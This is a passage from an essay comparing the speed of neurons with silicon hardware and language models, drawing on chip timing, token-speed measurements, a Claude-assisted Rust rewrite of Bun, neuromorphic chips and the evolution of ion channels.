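Zheng and Meister suggest that the cause is historical. Early nervous systems steered a body towards food, and a body can go in only one direction at a time. If thinking grew out of steering, it may have inherited the same restriction. This is also a lock-in argument, but it concerns the brain's organisation rather than sodium channels, and the evidence for it is thin. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister suggested instead that the billions of neurons may be busy switching between tasks. A driver, for example, needs a different 10 bits from the road, the mirror and the speedometer within a second or two.

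Faster neurons would still speed up thought. If every channel, membrane, axon and synapse ran ten times faster, with the wiring unchanged, everything inside the brain would take a tenth of the time, including a train of thought. The person would still have one thought at a time, but would have ten times as many in the same period. Raising only the maximum firing rate would do much less, because most cortical neurons rarely come near it.

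The speed of thought therefore depends on how long a neural step takes and how many steps each choice needs. At 10 bits a second, each bit takes 100 milliseconds, enough for about 20 steps of 5 milliseconds. Classic experiments on choice suggest an even slower rate. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes W. E. Hick's 1952 finding that reaction time rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options. Zheng and Meister take a rate of 5 bits a second from this work. At that rate, doubling the options adds 200 milliseconds, or about 40 steps.

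Nobody knows why a choice takes so long. *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* proposes that people respond slowly because neurons fire at a limited rate, so their spikes take time to convey a message. A simulation based on this idea reproduces several known patterns in reaction times. If this is right, higher firing rates would make choices quicker, but so might having more neurons carry the same message, provided that their noise was independent.

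The body limits what an animal could do with a faster brain. Jiang cites the neuroscientist György Buzsáki's suggestion that the speed of muscles determines the speed of the brain. Mammals' brains vary in volume by a factor of several thousand, yet their main rhythms have similar frequencies, and the proteins that contract their muscles are also much alike. An animal with a brain ten times faster but the same muscles would often still be limited by how fast it could move. It would gain most on long chains of thought that involve no movement, which are also the tasks where extra neurons help least.

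## How much faster silicon is, from transistors to whole tasks

Silicon should have its greatest advantage in long chains of thought, where faster parts would help most. The size of the advantage depends on which step one times. A transistor switches about a billion times faster than a neuron responds, but a language model writes only about 10 to 150 times faster than a person speaks. In one well-documented programming project, each copy of a model seems to have worked at roughly a human engineer's pace.

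### The 10,000-fold estimate

In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs 1,000 transistor switchings, one after another, to do the work of one spike. A transistor can switch at least a billion times a second, and they take the fastest neurons to fire 100 times a second, so the machine's advantage is

10⁹ / (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

The 1,000 is the number of transistor switchings that must happen one after another, not the total number of transistors. A circuit could use any number of transistors for each neuron, and those that switch simultaneously would add no delay. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pulse whose strength changes 999 times along its route, with each change depending on the one before, and they consider this generous to the neuron. They offer the result as a lower bound on what physics allows, not as a forecast. They also leave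 out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, though they would be surprised if it needed well over 1,000 switchings in sequence.

A rough count of logic gates, the small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation, makes it believable that a circuit built for the purpose could run 10,000 times faster than a neuron. Adding up 10,000 inputs in pairs takes 14 rounds, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. With the multiplications included, one layer of an artificial network might be 200 gates deep. Beniaguev and colleagues needed about seven layers to match their model of a pyramidal neuron, so each millisecond of the neuron's activity takes a chain of about 1,400 gates. At 10 picoseconds a gate, the chain takes 14 nanoseconds, about 70,000 times less than a millisecond. Wires and memory would add to the delay and reduce this speedup.

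The 100 Hz figure is far too low as a maximum firing rate, but the estimate depends on how many neural steps can follow one another in a second. At 5 to 10 milliseconds a step, that number is 100 to 200, so 100 Hz is at the low end of the right range.

The main objection is that neither a transistor switching nor a clock cycle is a unit of thought. Erdil (2024) raised it against the same kind of comparison before the book came out, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. He argues that a chip does nothing useful in a nanosecond, and that throughput is a more sensible measure. By his estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as one H100 chip. A language model of the time used 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations for each token, so a brain has enough throughput for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that the models of early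 2024 did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

But throughput is a poor measure of how fast a chain of dependent steps runs. A person speaks at about seven tokens a second, whatever the brain's throughput, because the brain can't use all its parallel capacity on one sentence. Erdil's argument is stronger for existing machines. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their estimate holds "on current hardware", which is true of single transistors, but nobody has built a computer with a separate circuit for every neuron in a human brain. The chips that run AI models share their circuits among billions of weights, which loses most of the speed.

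### Where a chip loses its speed

The table lists event times for one of these chips, Nvidia's A100, from the transistor level up to a token. The cycle, memory and multiplication times come from Erdil's post, and the transistor and wire times are typical of modern chips. The last column shows how many times each event could happen in sequence during a 10-millisecond neural step.

| Event | Approximate time | Number in 10 ms |
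|---|---|---|
| A transistor switches | 1–10 picoseconds | 1–10 billion |
| A signal travels 1 mm along a chip wire | 0.1 nanoseconds | 100 million |
| One clock cycle | 0.7 nanoseconds | 14 million |
| A read from the nearest memory | 21 nanoseconds | 470,000 |
| A read from the larger shared memory on the chip | 140–250 nanoseconds | 40,000–70,000 |
| The smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 microseconds | 2,200 |
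| A matrix multiplication that keeps the chip busy | 100 microseconds | 100 |
| One token from a model with 100 layers | 20 milliseconds | half |

Resistance and capacitance slow signals in a chip's wires, as they do in axons, and the delay in a thin wire grows with the square of its length. Chip designers break long wires up with small amplifiers that renew the signal, somewhat as the nodes of a myelinated axon do. The signal then travels at about 10 million metres a second, some 80,000 times faster than in the fastest vertebrate axons. That ratio is much smaller than the 2.5 million implied by the speeds Bostrom quotes, which are 120 metres a second for axons and the speed of light for optical signals. Crossing a chip 30 millimetres wide takes about four clock cycles.

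A signal can pass through at most a few dozen gates in one clock cycle. Fetching data for the arithmetic units takes about 30 cycles even from the nearest memory, and 200 to 350 from the larger shared memory. Reading a big model's weights from the separate memory packages takes longer still.

Artificial neural networks compute mostly by matrix multiplication, in which the chip multiplies a layer's inputs by that layer's weights and adds up the products. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes 4.5 microseconds, or about 6,300 cycles, because the chip has to set up the job and wait for memory several times. A short job also leaves most of the arithmetic units idle. To get close to the chip's advertised throughput, engineers give it multiplications big enough to take 100 microseconds or more. At 100 microseconds, the chip's speed advantage over a 10-millisecond neural step has fallen from a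 billionfold to a hundredfold.

### Heat and the end of faster clocks

Faster clocks used to bring all these times down together. *Are speed superintelligences feasible for modern ML*, a question posted on an online forum, gives the stall in clock speeds as its main reason for doubt. Intel sold the first 3 GHz processor in 2002. Ten years later, the highest base rate on a production chip was 5.5 GHz, and enthusiasts cooling a processor with liquid nitrogen had reached 8.79 GHz. The chips that run AI models are slower, at 1 to 2 GHz.

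Heat stopped the rise. Every switching charges a small capacitance C to a voltage V, so at a clock rate f a chip's power grows as

power ∝ C × V² × f

For decades, each generation of smaller transistors also ran at a lower voltage, which made it possible to raise the clock frequency. That ended in the early 2000s because of the 60 mV limit on conventional transistors. They switch so gradually that lowering the voltage further either lets too much current leak through the transistors that are off or lets too little flow through those that are on.

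Engineers can still make chips run a neural network layer much faster, even though clock speeds have stalled, because a layer takes far more than a few clock cycles. A multiplication that takes 100 microseconds lasts about 140,000 cycles, and engineers can greatly reduce that number without raising the clock speed.

A commenter under Erdil's post who works on AI chips described the extreme case, in which every weight has its own multiplier and the chip never has to fetch anything from memory. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The commenter estimated that this machine could run about a million times faster than a brain.

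In one reply, the same design has 10¹⁵ multipliers, one for each synapse by the highest of the usual estimates. The silicon would cover almost two square kilometres. Light takes more than 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so the whole machine could exchange signals at most 300,000 times a second. That is still about 3,000 times the brain's hundred steps a second. Stacking the silicon would shorten the distances but make the heat harder to remove. An H100 draws 700 watts, so at full speed this much silicon would use more than a trillion watts, about a third of the world's electricity. A machine whose parts sat idle most of the time, as cortical neurons do, would need far less power.

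These figures are consistent with the 10,000-fold estimate as a rough bound for one circuit. In a system with as many connections as a brain, distance and heat could make the practical speedup smaller.

### A hundred layers, a hundred times a second

A language model produces each token by passing numbers through its layers in order. It normally can't begin the next token until it has chosen the current one, so its layers form one long serial chain. Suppose that a model has 100 layers and writes 100 tokens a second:

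100 layers × 100 tokens per second = 10,000 layer-steps per second

A brain whose neural steps take 10 milliseconds completes 100 steps per second. A machine that completes 10,000 steps per second takes 100 times as many, or 50 times as many if a neural step takes 5 milliseconds. Bostrom's comparison of clock rate with firing rate gave a factor of 10 million.

Memory traffic accounts for much of the difference. If the model uses 50 billion one-byte weights for each token, every layer has 500 million of them. One H100 takes about 150 microseconds to read that many, which is more than the 100 microseconds available. Splitting each layer among eight chips cuts the reading to 19 microseconds, but the chips must then take time to exchange their results before the next layer can start.

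A layer and a neural step do different amounts of work. The layer in this example performs 500 million multiplications. On Olin-Ammentorp's figures, a brain processes at least 700 billion synaptic events in 10 milliseconds, about 1,400 times as many, though most of them have nothing to do with the sentence the person is composing. The layer can compare the current token with every earlier one in a text of many thousands of words, which no person can do in a hundredth of a second. The factor of 100 therefore compares the lengths of two sequences made of different kinds of steps, and it doesn't measure how much faster the machine thinks.

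Comparing output avoids this difficulty, at least for writing. At two tokens a word, a machine that generates 100 tokens a second writes 50 words a second. The expert typist in Zheng and Meister's example types two words a second, so the machine is 25 times faster.

Silicon's speed advantage shrinks as tasks get harder. In a comment on his post, Erdil estimated it at ten orders of magnitude or more for multiplying two 32-bit numbers, but only about 1.3 orders of magnitude for writing text. The advantage can even reverse. He pointed out that in 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers needed far more time than the best human players to match them. The advantage shrinks partly because developers trade some speed for quality, since a model with fewer layers would answer sooner but less well.

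### Token speeds in 2026

Erdil assumed a model with 100 layers, each needing two serial multiplications of 100 microseconds. Each token therefore takes at least 20 milliseconds, which limits the model to 50 tokens a second. He gave this as the reason no one had seen language models run much faster.

Several services have since passed that limit. The 100 microseconds applied to a chip kept fully busy, but a provider willing to leave arithmetic units idle can split the work into smaller pieces. If all 200 multiplications took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, a token would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model would write about 1,100 tokens a second.

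Ordinary services are still much closer to 50 tokens a second. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* describes a Chinese model that uses 49 billion weights for each token and writes 78.1 tokens a second, not far from the worked example. *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article from the summer of 2026, gives rough figures of 100 tokens a second for the fast version of OpenAI's Codex and 150 for the fast version of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

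The highest speeds come from Cerebras, which makes each chip from a whole wafer of silicon, about the size of a dinner plate. The wafer holds 44 billion bytes of memory right beside the arithmetic units, so the weights don't have to come from separate packages. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports a test of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights. At four bits each, the weights fill 500 billion bytes, and Cerebras spreads them over about 20 machines. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second, 6.7 times the speed of the fastest service that used ordinary AI chips and 23 times the median.

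In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced speeds of up to 750 tokens a second for GPT‑5.6 Sol on the same hardware, up to 14 times its standard speed. Cerebras (2026) gives the same figure. Both companies sell the service, and 750 is a maximum rather than an average. A 14-fold speedup implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, almost exactly Erdil's limit. His calculation still describes the economical way to run a model, with each chip serving many users at once.

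Smaller models can run faster. In a May 2025 press release, Cerebras quoted Artificial Analysis's measurements of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights.

| Model and service | Tokens per second | Multiple of ordinary speech |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, standard (implied by OpenAI's figures) | 54 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 12 |
| Codex, fast version | about 100 | 15 |
| Opus 4.8, fast version | about 150 | 22 |
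| GPT‑5.6 Sol on Cerebras (company figure) | up to 750 | 112 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 147 |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Nvidia's Blackwell chips (2025) | 1,038 | 156 |
| Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras (2025) | 2,522 | 378 |

The last column is based on speech at 200 words a minute. Multiplying token speed by the number of layers would overstate the serial speed of some of these systems. Cerebras, for example, runs Kimi with speculative decoding, in which a faster method guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in one pass. When the guesses are right, a single pass through the layers yields several tokens.

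A user's wait also depends on more than token speed. In the Kimi test, the system took 5.6 seconds to read a 10,000-token request, reason about it and write a 500-token answer. At 981 tokens a second, writing the answer took about half a second, so reading and reasoning took most of the rest. The same request took 163.7 seconds on the model developer's own service.

Longer reasoning offsets some of the speed gain. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)*, OpenAI's flagship model, at its most thorough setting, took 208 seconds to reach the first token of its answer. It averaged 19.1 minutes per task in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with a median of 12.5 minutes for models of similar price. Generating tokens faster lets a model reason further in the same time, and developers have often preferred that to a quicker answer.

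Token speeds could rise much more. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that a program a model wrote in about 1.5 seconds might be written in 10 milliseconds. Its suggestions include building the weights permanently into a chip, merging several layers into one wide one, and running the chip at 100 GHz while immersed in coolant. The clock rate is the least convincing part, since it is more than ten times the record for processors cooled with liquid nitrogen. Merging layers and shortening the model's written reasoning look more realistic because they remove serial steps and don't require faster transistors, though they may reduce quality somewhat.

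### Model neurons that run fast, and brains that run slow

Language models differ so much from brains that their speed is weak evidence of how fast silicon could run a brain's computation. Two kinds of machine imitate neurons more closely, and they give opposite results.

Neuromorphic chips use circuits that copy the behaviour of neurons. BrainScaleS, a system developed at Heidelberg University, gives each model neuron an analogue circuit in which a real voltage rises, leaks away and triggers a spike. This voltage follows nearly the same equation as the voltage across a neuron's membrane, so the system doesn't calculate it step by step. The current version runs about 1,000 times faster than living neurons, and an earlier one ran about 10,000 times faster.

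The speed comes from the time constant, because a circuit designer can choose both the resistance and the capacitance that set it. Mendolia, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuromodulable Current-Mode Silicon Neuron for Robust and Adaptive Neuromorphic Systems*, give the formula for their own design:

τ = C × U / (κ × I)

C is the capacitance, U is the thermal voltage (kT/e, about 26 mV), κ is a transistor property with a value slightly below one, and I is the leak current, which the designer sets. A capacitor of half a picofarad with a leak of 2 picoamperes has a time constant of about 9 milliseconds, close to that of a human cortical cell. A leak 1,000 times larger would cut it to about 9 microseconds. Living cells can shorten their time constants this way only within narrow limits, and even the octopus cells of the auditory brainstem get no lower than about 0.2 milliseconds.

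Mendolia and colleagues built their circuit with an old manufacturing process and measured its energy use at 40 to 200 picojoules per spike. Lennie's figures put a human cortical spike and its effects at about 200 picojoules, but that total includes thousands of synapses, while the circuit's figure covers only the neuron itself.

Analogue chips are fast, but each can model only a small network. A chip in the current BrainScaleS system has 512 neurons and about 130,000 synapses, so simulating a human brain would take well over 100 million chips. The links between them would also have to carry 1,000 times as many spikes a second as the axons they replace.

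Supercomputers can simulate much larger networks, but more slowly. In 2025, a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The simulation ran about 30 times slower than a living mouse's cortex.

A digital simulation is slower because it has to calculate what happens physically in the analogue circuit. The mouse model divides each neuron into many compartments, each with its own voltage and several kinds of channel, and each processor updates many compartments in turn. If each step covers a tenth of a millisecond, a second of activity takes 10,000 steps. To keep up with the animal, the machine would have to finish each step in a tenth of a millisecond, including the time needed to pass spikes among tens of thousands of processors that must stay synchronised.

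Simulations run faster when the neurons are simpler. In 2023, a German group used a cluster of reprogrammable chips to simulate the roughly 77,000 neurons beneath a square millimetre of cortex at about 20 times real-time speed. Each simulated neuron had a single voltage and no branches. The speed of a digital simulation therefore depends on how many neurons it has, how detailed each one is and how far the spikes must travel between processors.

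In *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations*, Fono, Wedlich and colleagues (2026) prove that even a very simple model neuron can be hard for a digital computer to simulate. For some inputs, the time needed to compute the output to n correct digits grows faster than any power of n, assuming a widely held conjecture in computer science is true. This does not rule out fast simulation, because the result concerns the worst case and a guaranteed precision. Real neurons are noisy, so a simulation that is correct to three or four digits is already more exact than the cell it models.

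Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate covers only the abstract work that a neuron does for thought, not full simulation, so the slow mouse cortex simulation does not refute it. Nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail that work requires. If spikes and a few slow variables are enough, dedicated hardware could run thousands of times faster than a brain. If thought depends on the state of individual branches and channels, the circuits would have to be much larger and the wires between them longer.

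### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

One of the best-documented examples of a completed project is the translation of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude did this in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he isn't a neutral witness, but he gives unusually detailed figures.

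The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 workflows over 11 days. In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote or fixed code, two others looked for mistakes in it and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 64 copies ran at once, in four workflows of 16. The result passed Bun's whole test suite, which makes more than a million checks, though users later found 19 new faults. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

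A year is 33 times as long as 11 days. Part of that factor comes from having more workers and part from longer hours.

| | Three engineers (Sumner's estimate) | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 3 | 64 |
| Elapsed time | 1 year | 11 days |
| Worker-days by the calendar | about 1,100 | about 700 |
| Hours at work | about 5,500 | about 17,000 |

The hours are based on an engineer working 230 eight-hour days a year and all 64 copies running around the clock. Each copy did about one and a half times as much as an engineer over the same calendar period, but only about a third as much per hour worked. Both results are rough, since the engineers' year is a guess and fewer than 64 copies may have been running for much of the time. Even if only 20 were running on average, each would have done about as much per hour as an engineer. Most of the speed-up therefore came from running many copies without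 breaks, not from each one working quickly.

The token counts are consistent with this. Claude wrote 690 million tokens during the project, or about 730 a second. Across 64 copies, that is about 11 tokens a second each, or between five and six words. A single copy can write several times faster, so the copies must have spent much of their time reading or waiting. Together they read 5.9 billion tokens of new material, about 97 a second for each copy. That is roughly 2,900 words a minute, about 12 times a typical human speed of 240.

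Most of the project's time went into getting the code to work rather than writing it. At its fastest, Claude produced 1,300 lines a minute, and at that rate the whole program would have taken seven hours. "Absolutely none of it worked yet", Sumner writes of the code at this stage. Gergely Orosz gives the time each stage took in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Writing and reviewing the first version took about two days, and clearing some 16,000 compiler errors took about 12 hours. Getting the tests to pass took about two days on the rented server where the copies of Claude worked, and three more on the systems that check Bun on every type of computer it supports. The stages had to come in order because a program can't run its tests until it compiles.

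Extra copies sometimes made things slower. Within two minutes of the first full run, several copies were undoing one another's work by issuing conflicting commands to the system that stores the code. Sumner had to stop them and change their instructions. Later, a single slow search could freeze the shared disk for minutes.

Few large jobs divide up as well as this one. The code was in 1,448 separate files, each with an original to copy, and the test suite showed when the translation was right. Orosz adds that such a project needs an engineer who knows the program very well. Designing a new program involves longer chains of decisions, so 64 copies would probably save less time, and the speed of each one would matter more. Generating tokens faster would have helped with Bun too, but only until compiling and testing took up most of the time. Some of Bun's tests take more than a minute to run.

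## Whether evolution could have replaced the parts

Silicon shows that parts faster than neurons can exist, but the lock-in argument holds only if evolution had no viable path from ion channels to such parts.

### The valley between two designs

A popular version of the lock-in argument begins with diffusion. Early life moved energy and information by letting molecules drift, and later life built on that. A different signalling system would need many new parts, each harmful until the others were in place. Selection would remove each part as it appeared, so animals stayed at their local optimum. Diffusion doesn't limit the speed of a spike, but the argument applies just as well to proteins that must change shape to let ions through.

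A short calculation shows how high such a barrier can be. Suppose that two mutations together would help an animal, but that the first alone reduces its offspring by a fraction s. Mutation keeps producing carriers of the first, at a rate u per birth, and selection keeps removing them, so their share of the population settles at about u/s. In a population of N animals, the second mutation then appears in one of these carriers about

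N × (u/s) × u times per generation

Suppose an improvement needs two mutations, and having only one of them is a 1 per cent disadvantage. In a population of a million animals with a mutation rate of 1 in 100 million, the pair arises once in 100 million generations. If the improvement needs a third mutation, and every incomplete set is harmful, the wait is roughly a million times longer. A whole new signalling system would presumably need dozens of mutations.

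The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A population of a trillion tiny sea creatures would produce the pair of mutations once every hundred generations. The first mutation can also spread by chance if it is harmless, or by selection if it helps. The argument therefore needs evidence that the intermediate stages were harmful. There is little such evidence for nerve signalling, because nobody knows what the stages would have been.

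A favourite illustration is an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. They live in flasks of liquid containing a little glucose and also citrate, which this species normally can't take up when oxygen is present. One population began to feed on the citrate after more than 30,000 generations, or about 15 years. When Lenski's team restarted the experiment from frozen samples, later samples from that population sometimes evolved the ability again but the original strain never did, so some earlier mutation must have made the ability easier to evolve.

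This is good evidence that an innovation can depend on a lineage's history, but it is a poor model of lock-in. The bacteria did evolve the new ability, and they did so by reusing a part. They already had a gene for a citrate transporter that they use without oxygen, and a duplication put a copy next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Nothing suggests that they had to pass through a series of harmful stages. In 2016, another laboratory grew *E. coli* in conditions that favored citrate use more strongly and obtained the same ability in as few as 12 generations.

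The palaeontologist Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, raises a different objection. He believes that evolution has few workable options and keeps finding the same ones. Most other microbes can use citrate, he points out, and some wild *E. coli* can too, with genes that bacteria pass to one another. He accepts that chance decided what happened in Lenski's flask but calls this "of only parochial relevance". His objection is convincing for citrate, which other lineages could already use, but it doesn't extend to nerves, because no known organism signals by anything faster than a spike.

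Evolution can also work around an old mechanism without removing it. Oxygen crosses the lung wall by diffusion, but breathing and blood flow carry it nearly all the rest of the way. Evolution can also duplicate a gene and change only one copy, as happened with the sodium channel in electric fish. Both are easier than replacement, which may be why they are so common.

### What else depends on the signal

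A better argument for lock-in is that much of the body relies on the same signals. A muscle contracts when a change in voltage raises the calcium level inside its cells. Cells in the pancreas release insulin after a similar voltage change lets calcium in. Sense organs turn light, sound and touch into membrane voltages. Before a young mammal opens its eyes, waves of spikes in the retina help wire its visual system. A mutation that altered these signals everywhere would disturb all of these processes at once.

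Brunet and Arendt (2016), in *From damage response to action potentials*, argue that this dependence on calcium is older than animals. A rise in calcium makes both plant and animal cells contract and release the contents of packets called vesicles. Muscle cells specialised in contraction, and neurons in release.

But the dependence applies mainly to the two ends of a nerve cell. The input end has to respond to what other cells produce, and the output end has to release transmitter. In between, the axon could carry the signal by any means, as long as something at the far end converted it into a pulse of calcium.

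Evolution has already made one substitution of this kind. The ancestors of our sodium channels probably passed mostly calcium, which is poorly suited to carrying signals alone because it is toxic in large amounts and triggers other processes wherever it enters. Once some channels passed sodium, which is nearly inert, the axon could use it to carry the spike while the terminal kept its calcium channels. The spike still worked on the same principle, so this change counts as retuning, but it shows that the middle of the pathway can change while the ends stay the same.

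Some single-celled organisms have even replaced the mechanism they use to contract. *Vorticella*, a bell-shaped pond creature, sits on a stalk that snaps back when something touches it. Most cells contract with actin and myosin, the proteins that drive our muscles, but the stalk uses a different and faster protein. *Actinocoryne*, which is only distantly related, pulls back by suddenly dismantling the stiff protein tubes that hold it out. In both, calcium still triggers the movement. Brunet and Arendt suggest that keeping the old trigger let each new mechanism work beside the old one before replacing it. A faster axon could have evolved in the same way, but the new mechanism would have had to work with the old signal at both ends.

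### How old the parts are

Potassium channels are the oldest of the three main families. Bacterial and human potassium channels have almost the same short string of amino acids at the narrowest point of the pore (Fux, Mehta and colleagues, 2018, *Eukaryotic Voltage-Gated Sodium Channels*). Sodium and calcium channels have four similar domains and evolved from a channel with one. A duplication probably produced a protein with two domains, and a second duplication produced one with four.

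In *NALCN/Cch1 channelosome subunits originated in early eukaryotes* (2025), Senatore, Mayorova and colleagues searched the proteins of 185 species, including animals, fungi, plants and many microbes, and found nearly 1,500 candidate four-domain channels. In the family tree they drew, animal sodium channels and the two main groups of animal calcium channels lie on three separate branches. Each branch also includes channels from single-celled organisms, so the families had probably split before animals evolved. Brunet and Arendt place the first four-domain channels in the last common ancestor of animals, plants and fungi, which probably lived more than 1.5 billion years ago. By that estimate, the parts Linden criticizes are more than twice as old as his figure of 600 million years.

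The fast sodium channel is younger. Choanoflagellates, the closest living single-celled relatives of animals, have a related channel that lets sodium, potassium and calcium through equally well. Fux and colleagues report that it takes more than 10 milliseconds to open fully and about 12 seconds to recover completely, while a squid's channels support spikes that last one or two milliseconds. Replacing one amino acid in the choanoflagellate channel with positively charged lysine makes it pass only sodium. Spafford (2023), in *A governance of ion selectivity based on the occupancy of the “beacon”*, describes similar swaps that turn calcium channels into sodium channels and back.

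Jellyfish already have sodium channels almost as fast and selective as those of squid and frogs. Their channels carry the lysine in the second domain, while those of nearly all other animals carry it in the third, so animals may have evolved sodium selectivity twice. Snails and many other invertebrates also make a version of one calcium channel with an altered outer loop that lets sodium through. Since lineages came to use sodium through such different changes, it is probably a good ion for carrying current. It is abundant in seawater and blood, and it does little harm inside a cell.

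### From wound to spike

Brunet and Arendt propose how cells came to signal with voltage. All cells keep calcium out, because it forms insoluble lumps with phosphate, which cells use to handle energy. Calcium is at least 10,000 times more concentrated in seawater than inside a cell, so a sudden inflow is the first sign of a torn membrane. In animal and plant cells, the inflow makes a ring of actin and myosin contract around the hole and makes vesicles fuse with the membrane to patch it. This fusion uses some of the same proteins that release neurotransmitter at a synapse.

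On Brunet and Arendt's account, the next step was a channel that let in a little calcium when the membrane was stretched, so that the cell could respond before it tore. Voltage-gated channels came later and amplified the signal. They think this happened in the flagellum, the whip-like thread many single cells swim with, because a spike can make the whole thread change its beat at once. The green alga *Chlamydomonas* still produces spikes only in its flagella. In animals, the spikes spread to the rest of the cell, and cells that had sensed, contracted and secreted came to specialize in different jobs.

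The early part of this history has good support, since wound repair works similarly in plants and animals. The origin in the flagellum is less certain. Lineages that lost their flagella have nearly always lost the four-domain channels too, which is consistent with that origin. But calcium stops the flagellar beat in some species, speeds it up in others and reverses it in others, so it is hard to say what calcium did in the common ancestor.

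If the account is right, nerves use calcium because cells first had to guard against it. Any cell that handles energy with phosphate would face the same danger, so the use of calcium may not be an accident of history. If it was an accident, it happened to life as a whole long before there were neurons.

### Animals that lost their sodium channels

Animals can live without some parts of the system. Fux and colleagues list several groups that lack the fast sodium channel gene: roundworms (nematodes), sea urchins and their relatives, acorn worms, and parasitic flatworms. They know of no animal group that has lost calcium channels. We would expect this difference if parts persist because the body depends on them. In most invertebrates the fast sodium channel seems to work only in nerves, whereas every tissue needs calcium channels.

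The nematode *C. elegans* finds food, mates and learns with 302 neurons and no voltage-gated sodium channels. Many of its neurons signal with graded voltages, which fade with distance but work well enough in an animal a millimetre long. At least one type of neuron fires spikes carried by calcium. Fux and colleagues link losses of the sodium channel to simple nervous systems and, in many cases, a parasitic life.

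Losing a part is much easier than replacing it with a better one, and none of these animals gained speed. They do show that evolution can remove even the channel that produces the fast spike when an animal has little need for it. Vertebrates instead gained copies of the channel's gene and now have ten versions, including one used mainly in the heart and another in skeletal muscle. A mutation in the heart's version doesn't necessarily affect the brain, so our sodium channels should be freer to change than an insect's, which depend on a single gene.

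### Whether neurons evolved twice

If nerves signal with ions only because one lineage happened to start that way, a lineage that evolved nerves separately might have used something else. The best candidates for such a lineage are the ctenophores, or comb jellies, transparent marine predators that swim with rows of beating hairs. They have nerves and muscles, yet several recent analyses place them on the first branch of the animal family tree, before sponges and placozoans (tiny flat animals), which have no neurons. If so, either neurons evolved twice, or they evolved once and sponges and placozoans both lost them. Some biologists still put sponges on the first branch, which would make a single origin easier to accept.

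Moroz (2023), in *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling*, argues for two origins of neurons. Ctenophores don't produce acetylcholine, serotonin, dopamine, noradrenaline, adrenaline or histamine, which are among the main small transmitters in our own nervous system. Instead, they have several dozen signalling peptides (short protein chains), nearly all with no known relatives in other animals. Their synapses also look different, with a layer of vesicles, a membrane compartment and a mitochondrion stacked in a fixed order.

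The missing transmitters are weaker evidence than they seem. Moroz himself thinks acetylcholine and the amines in this list evolved later, in the bilaterians, the large group that includes insects, worms and vertebrates. Jellyfish branched off before the bilaterians arose, and most biologists accept that their neurons share an origin with ours. If he is right about the timing, the first neurons lacked these transmitters, and ctenophores would lack them whether neurons arose once or twice. The peptides are better evidence, although short sequences change quickly, so a distant relationship can become impossible to recognise.

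*Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore* (Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues, 2023) reported another difference, that five neurons in the net under a very young comb jelly's skin shared one continuous outer membrane, with no synapses between them. The researchers found this by cutting the animal into thin slices, photographing them with an electron microscope and rebuilding its cells in three dimensions. Consistent with a shared membrane, a dye injected at the two-cell stage of the embryo marked half of the body but reached nerve-net cells throughout it. The finding is strange because biologists have regarded separate neurons as the basic units of every nervous system since Santiago Ramón y Cajal's work more than a century ago.

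The fused net is probably only part of the system. Moroz notes that only 5 of the 33 reconstructed cells were fused, and that many of the others had ordinary chemical synapses. He also lists fused neurons in other animals, including those that form the squid's giant axon. He still counts the fused net as further support for a separate origin, which is hard to reconcile with his view that such nets are probably later specialisations. If they are, ctenophores could have evolved the net long after their first neurons, however those arose. Burkhardt and colleagues leave open how many times neurons evolved, and note that they examined only an early stage of life.

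What the fused cells use to signal matters most for the lock-in argument. They have active genes for a calcium channel, 35 potassium channels and two unselective relatives of the sodium channel. Nobody has yet shown how a signal crosses the net. Parts of it are only 50 to 60 nanometres wide, which should resist current strongly, and ctenophores conduct signals more slowly than the nerve nets of other animals. These types of channel are familiar, though, and other researchers have recorded spikes from ctenophore muscles and comb cells.

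In *Revisiting nerve nets*, Jokura and Jékely (2026) treat the ctenophore net as a convergent solution for coordinating a whole sheet of tissue. They show how much the wiring of simple nervous systems varies. In the inner net of a small *Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish, 20 neurons touch their neighbours through interlocking finger-like projections and have no chemical synapses. Other nets release peptides that drift to any cell with the right receptor. Some jellyfish synapses work equally well in both directions.

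There are two kinds of theory about how such nets began. In "wiring first" theories, neurons first served to pass electrical excitation across a tissue so that it moved as one. In "chemical first" theories, cells already coordinated by secreting signals, and only later grew long branches to deliver them. A second origin of neurons is easier to imagine on the chemical account, because every animal has secretory cells that could become neurons. On either account, many ways of connecting cells evolved, and all the known ones join cells that use ion channels.

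### Spikes without neurons

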